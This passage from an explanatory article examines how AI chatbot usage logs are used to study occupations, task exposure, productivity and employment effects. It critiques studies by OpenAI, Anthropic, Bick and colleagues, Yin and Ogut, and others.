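OpenAI has since studied users whose occupations it knows. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) analysed more than 800,000 work-related messages from the individual accounts of people in the United States who had given their role when they signed up for ChatGPT Business. The study covers eight occupational groups: customer experience, design, engineering, finance, human resources, legal, marketing and sales.

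A model matched each message to one detailed O*NET activity, and the researchers compared that activity with the sender's occupation. They counted an activity as generic if it resembled work found in most of the occupational groups, though they made some decisions by hand, such as treating editing as generic. They counted each remaining message as within-occupation if its activity matched or closely resembled one in the sender's own occupation, and as cross-occupation otherwise.

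By this method, 61.5% of work messages were generic, 21.8% belonged to the sender's occupation and 16.8% belonged to another. The first figure supports Bick and colleagues' argument, since most work messages do not point to any particular occupation. The percentage depends on how "generic" is defined, though, and eight groups of mostly office-based workers will have a lot in common.

Chin and Richmond interpret the 16.8% as a sign that AI is broadening what people do at work. For example, a salesperson might now explore a dataset instead of sending it to an analyst. That surely happens, but some of these messages may involve ordinary parts of the sender's own job that O*NET lists under other occupations. The professor's data analysis could count as cross-occupation for this reason. Among designers, 75% of non-generic messages fell outside their occupation, and creating marketing materials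 was one of the common activities. Many designers would consider making a flyer or an advertisement design work.

The study cannot show how much of the 16.8% is new, because it has no data on what the same people did before they had ChatGPT or on whether a specialist later took over the work. Chin and Richmond found that cross-occupation messages were somewhat more common among typical users in the smallest workspaces (18.9%) than in those with more than 100 seats (16.3%). This fits the idea that people turn to AI when they have no specialist to ask, although people in small firms may already have had broader jobs.

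In their ChatGPT study, Chatterji and colleagues linked some users' messages to their occupations and found little difference between occupations. Making decisions and solving problems was among the top two activities in every occupational group with enough data to rank them. In sales, it was more common than selling or influencing others. People in different jobs may well want similar help from a chatbot, but a classifier given only the text would also make their work look more alike than it is.

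Anthropic's June 2026 report contains a similar puzzle about managers. The company surveyed Claude users and linked the answers of about 9,700 people to their sessions from mid-May to early June. Managers were 23% of respondents, but management tasks were only 4% of sessions. People in computer and mathematical occupations, by contrast, were about 30% of respondents, close to those occupations' share of use.

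Anthropic suggests that managers use Claude for tasks other than management, and notes that many respondents named judgement and management as abilities that AI lacks. Misclassification could also produce the gap. A manager who asks Claude to turn sales figures into a memo for the board is doing part of a manager's job, but the conversation looks like analysis or writing, so Claude may assign it to an analyst's task. In addition, the 23% is a share of people while the 4% is a share of sessions, so the gap would be wider if managers used Claude less often than programmers do, or were more willing to answer a survey. A breakdown of managers' own sessions by task would help show which explanation matters most.

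## What can usage data say about jobs, wages and productivity?

Usage data show which tasks people bring to a chatbot. To estimate effects on the economy, researchers also need to know how many workers use AI, how much it helps them and how employers respond, and usage data contain none of this. Studies that use these data to estimate effects on employment therefore add other data and assumptions, and their results depend heavily on what is added.

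### Why a large usage share need not mean high adoption

Bick and colleagues write the number of chats about a task as a product of three quantities:

chats about a task = the task's share of all work × its adoption rate × chats needed per use

Here are two tasks with invented numbers:

| | Drafting reports | Translating notices |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all work | 6% | 2% |
| Adoption rate | 40% | 40% |
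| Chats per use | 5 | 1 |
| Product | 0.12 | 0.008 |

Workers are equally likely to use AI for either task, but drafting generates 15 times as many chats because it is three times as common and takes five times as many chats per use. If the data contained only these two tasks, drafting would account for 94% of chats.

Researchers can partly correct for this by using employment statistics and O*NET ratings to estimate roughly how common each task is. The number of chats per use is harder to find, and it depends on whether a company counts messages or whole conversations.

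### From usage shares to productivity

Bick and colleagues also show how usage shares could contribute to an estimate of productivity:

overall gain = overall adoption × the sum, over all tasks, of (usage share × gain per task)

Overall adoption is the share of all work for which people use AI. The gain per task is how much more productive people are at that task when they use it. The formula assumes that every task needs the same number of chats per use, because otherwise a task's usage share would not equal its share of all AI-assisted work.

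Suppose people use AI only for the two tasks above, so that it assists 40% of 8%, or 3.2%, of all work. Suppose also that it makes drafting 30% more productive and translation 10% more productive. Drafting makes up 75% of the AI-assisted work, so the average gain is 25% and the overall gain is 0.8%. A researcher who used the 94% from the logs instead would get 0.92%. This is too high because drafting, which takes more chats, also has the larger gain. If translation had the larger gain, the estimate would be too low.

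The logs provide usage shares, but measuring overall adoption requires data on people who do not use AI, and measuring the gain per task requires a comparison with the same work done without it. Researchers have measured gains for some tasks in experiments, and they can survey workers about how much time they save. In a 2025 study for Anthropic, Tamkin and McCrory tried to use the conversations themselves to estimate the gains. Bick and colleagues point out that Tamkin and McCrory's figure for the whole economy assumes that everyone uses AI for the tasks it suits.

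The formula also assumes that the mix of work stays fixed, but people may spend more time on tasks where AI complements them and will spend less on tasks where it replaces them. Even an accurate productivity figure would therefore not show whether employment or wages will rise. That depends partly on the business decisions that Microsoft's researchers emphasize.

### How Anthropic turns usage into exposure

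Most studies of employment take a different route. They give each occupation an exposure score and test whether employment has changed more where scores are high. Massenkoff and McCrory developed one such score, called observed exposure, which Anthropic published in March 2026. They calculate it in four steps:

1. Take the tasks that a language model could make at least twice as fast, alone or with additional software, according to the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues.
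2. Count a task as covered if Claude's traffic contains enough work-related use of it.
3. Give full weight to fully automated use and half weight to augmentation.
4. Average across the occupation's tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

A clerk might spend half the week on a task that Claude automates, 30% on one where it augments people's work, and 20% on tasks that rarely appear in the data. The clerk's occupation would then score 50% + 15% + 0%, or 65%.

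Computer programmers score highest, at 75%. Customer service representatives come second, largely because of API traffic, and data entry keyers score 67%. About 30% of US workers, including cooks and bartenders, are in occupations that score zero. Computer and mathematical occupations as a group score 33%, although a language model could in theory speed up 94% of their tasks.

Augmentation gets half weight on the assumption that automated use is more likely to displace workers. That assumption is plausible, but the labels alone are not enough to confirm it.

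Anthropic found that for every 10-point increase in an occupation's observed exposure, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 0.6 percentage points less employment growth between 2024 and 2034. The ratings by Eloundou and colleagues alone show no such relationship. Because the projections are forecasts, this result shows that observed exposure is somewhat consistent with what government analysts expect, not that AI has reduced employment.

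A comparison of actual unemployment found no clear effect. The gap in unemployment between the quarter of workers most exposed to AI and those with zero exposure has barely changed since late 2022. The method could detect a difference of about one percentage point, so a smaller effect is possible. The two groups also differed greatly just before ChatGPT's release, when the exposed workers earned 47% more on average and were almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree.

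### Ten measures in one regression

If an exposure score describes an occupation, it should not matter much which chatbot the data come from. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, tested this with ten scores built from Claude and Copilot data. They used 13.1 million records of US workers from 2015 to 2024, taken from the American Community Survey, a government household survey. They ran the same regression for each score, comparing how employment changed after 2022 in more and less exposed occupations.

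All ten estimates are negative. Two of the scores correct for the platform's mix of occupations. Across the other eight, an increase of one standard deviation in exposure is associated with a fall in employment of between 0.12 and 0.22 percentage points. The smallest and largest of these estimates both come from consumer use of Claude, the smallest from the earliest data and the largest from February 2026. For weekly wages, estimates from the same eight scores range from almost no change to a fall of 0.75%.

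In a separate comparison, Yin and Ogut rebuilt Anthropic's score for three periods between August 2025 and February 2026, first using only consumer conversations and then only API records. Employment fell by 0.08 to 0.10 points in the estimates based on consumer conversations, but rose by 0.02 to 0.06 points in those based on API records.

They attribute the differences to who uses each platform. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer Claude conversations but only 3.4% of US employment, while food preparation accounts for 0.7% of conversations and 8.8% of employment. To correct for this, they divide each occupation's score by the ratio of its conversation share to its employment share. The estimate for Anthropic's score then shrinks by 93%, from a fall of 0.14 points to a fall of 0.01, and the estimate for Copilot shrinks by 42%, from 0.19 to 0.11.

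The employment estimates are too fragile to support precise conclusions:

- A statistical test does not quite reject the possibility that all ten scores have the same underlying employment effect, although it does for wages.
- None of the API estimates in the separate comparison is distinguishable from zero. In the main comparison, which uses each channel's raw conversation shares, both channels give negative estimates.
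- Without 2020 and 2021, the estimate for Anthropic's score falls almost to zero even before any correction. The consumer versions turn positive, and two of the three API versions turn negative.
- The main results calculate uncertainty by grouping workers by state, but exposure varies by occupation. When Yin and Ogut grouped workers by broad occupation instead, none of nine estimates was statistically significant.

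The pandemic probably explains much of the third point. In-person workers, who tend to have low exposure, lost more jobs in 2020 and then recovered. Exposed occupations could therefore appear to do worse by comparison after 2022 even if AI had no effect. Yin and Ogut also contradict themselves about earlier trends, reporting in one place that none of seven scores shows a significant difference in trends before 2022 and in another that six do.

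### Is the user base responsible?

The consumer and API channels serve different purposes as well as different people, since much API traffic comes from companies' automated systems. Even the same programmer could use both channels in one day for quite different tasks. This counts against Yin and Ogut's argument that the user base is the only relevant difference left because both channels use the same models and classifier.

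The 32% for computer and mathematical occupations is also the share of conversations that resemble those occupations' tasks, regardless of who the user was. The correction therefore assumes that the content of a conversation shows the user's occupation, and it is affected by the classifiers' bias towards generic activities.

The correction also raises the scores of large occupations that rarely appear in the data. It divides the scores of computer occupations by more than nine on average and multiplies those of food preparation by about 12. This makes sense if cooks would use Claude as much as programmers do once they had access to it, but it exaggerates cooks' exposure if they seldom use Claude because it cannot do much of their work. After the correction, the most exposed occupations are customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers. Cashiers do much of their work in person,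 so they probably rank high more because the occupation is large than because a chatbot can do their work. Yin and Ogut acknowledge that if a score consists only of conversation shares, the corrected score is just the occupation's share of employment.

Yin and Ogut describe Anthropic's score as weighted by conversation shares, but Anthropic describes a threshold. Once a task has enough use to count as covered, more conversations do not raise the score. The threshold already limits the influence of heavy use by programmers, so dividing by programmers' share of conversations may correct for a distortion that was largely absent.

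Reweighting also cannot correct for which tasks people choose to bring to AI within an occupation. If accountants use Claude mainly for the tasks where it works best, their conversations will not represent accounting as a whole. Yin and Ogut assume that this bias runs in the same direction as the bias between occupations, which lets them place the true effect between the original estimate and the reweighted one. They say current data are not enough to test this assumption.

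Their broader warning is still sound, and the best evidence for it is independent of the employment regression. Between Anthropic's first data release and its February 2026 data, 42% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking. The work itself cannot have changed that much in little more than a year, so a study that relies on one platform at one date may get a different answer from the next release.

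The choice of measure can reverse the relationship with projected job growth. Yin and Ogut calculate that an increase of one standard deviation in exposure is associated with 0.70 percentage points less projected growth over the decade using Anthropic's score, and 1.50 points less using Copilot's. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of workers who say they use AI is associated with 1.67 points more. These results show that widespread use is different from a risk of job loss, but they do not show that AI creates jobs, because adoption may be high in growing occupations for reasons unrelated to AI.

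### What surveys, employment records and employers add

| Source | What it observes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | What people ask for and what the AI produces | Non-users, users' occupations and what happens to the work afterwards |
| Worker survey | Users and non-users in known occupations | The content of requests, and AI that workers do not notice |
| Employment and payroll records | Jobs, hiring and pay | Whether AI caused a change |
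| Employer interviews | Employers' reasons for hiring or cutting staff | How many people they would have employed without AI |

The survey by Bick and colleagues supplies the adoption rates that the logs lack. Each wave has about 5,000 respondents, recruited online and weighted to match the US population aged 18 to 64. In May 2026, 45% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs. Across the four waves from August 2025, adoption exceeded 20% in four out of five detailed occupations, but 70% in only about one in six. No detailed task had an adoption rate above 70%, so even where AI is common, many people who do the same work do not use it.

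Whether a worker uses AI for a task depends more on the worker than on the task. The task alone explains only 11% of the variation in use. Accounting for the individual worker as well raises this to 44%, and age, education, race and sex explain little of the increase. An exposure score gives everyone in an occupation the same value, so it cannot show whether workers who use AI fare differently from colleagues who do not.

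Only 30% of customer service representatives and 27% of data entry keyers said in the survey that they used AI at work, yet both are among the three occupations with the highest observed exposure in Anthropic's logs. These findings are compatible because a company can automate customer inquiries through the API while its remaining representatives never use AI themselves. A survey of workers would miss this. Anthropic's score shows that some businesses automate the task, but not how many.

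Employment records provide the most direct evidence on jobs, and the clearest signs of an effect are among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from the payroll company ADP and found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, after controlling for firm-wide changes. Employment of experienced workers remained stable. Employers mainly adjusted the number of jobs rather than pay, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than augments it.

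This evidence depends partly on the chat logs, because Bick and colleagues list the study among those that use chat-based occupational shares to measure exposure. When Yin and Ogut used API data in one of the study's calculations, the decline shrank from 10% to 7.6%, so that result did not depend entirely on the original measure.

Anthropic found a similar but weaker pattern in a government household survey. After ChatGPT's release, people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in highly exposed occupations at a rate 14% lower than in 2022, relative to unexposed occupations. The result was barely statistically significant, and older workers showed no such fall. Unemployment among young people in exposed occupations did not rise, but those who were not hired may have stayed in other jobs or returned to education.

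Anthropic's November 2026 interviews at 58 companies also found few layoffs but reduced hiring. Interviews are useful because companies rarely announce a decision not to recruit, as CBS News notes. Some of the companies interviewed are delaying recruitment while they work out how AI changes their staffing needs. Part of the decline in entry-level jobs will be temporary if they resume hiring, but will last if they find they can manage without the extra staff.
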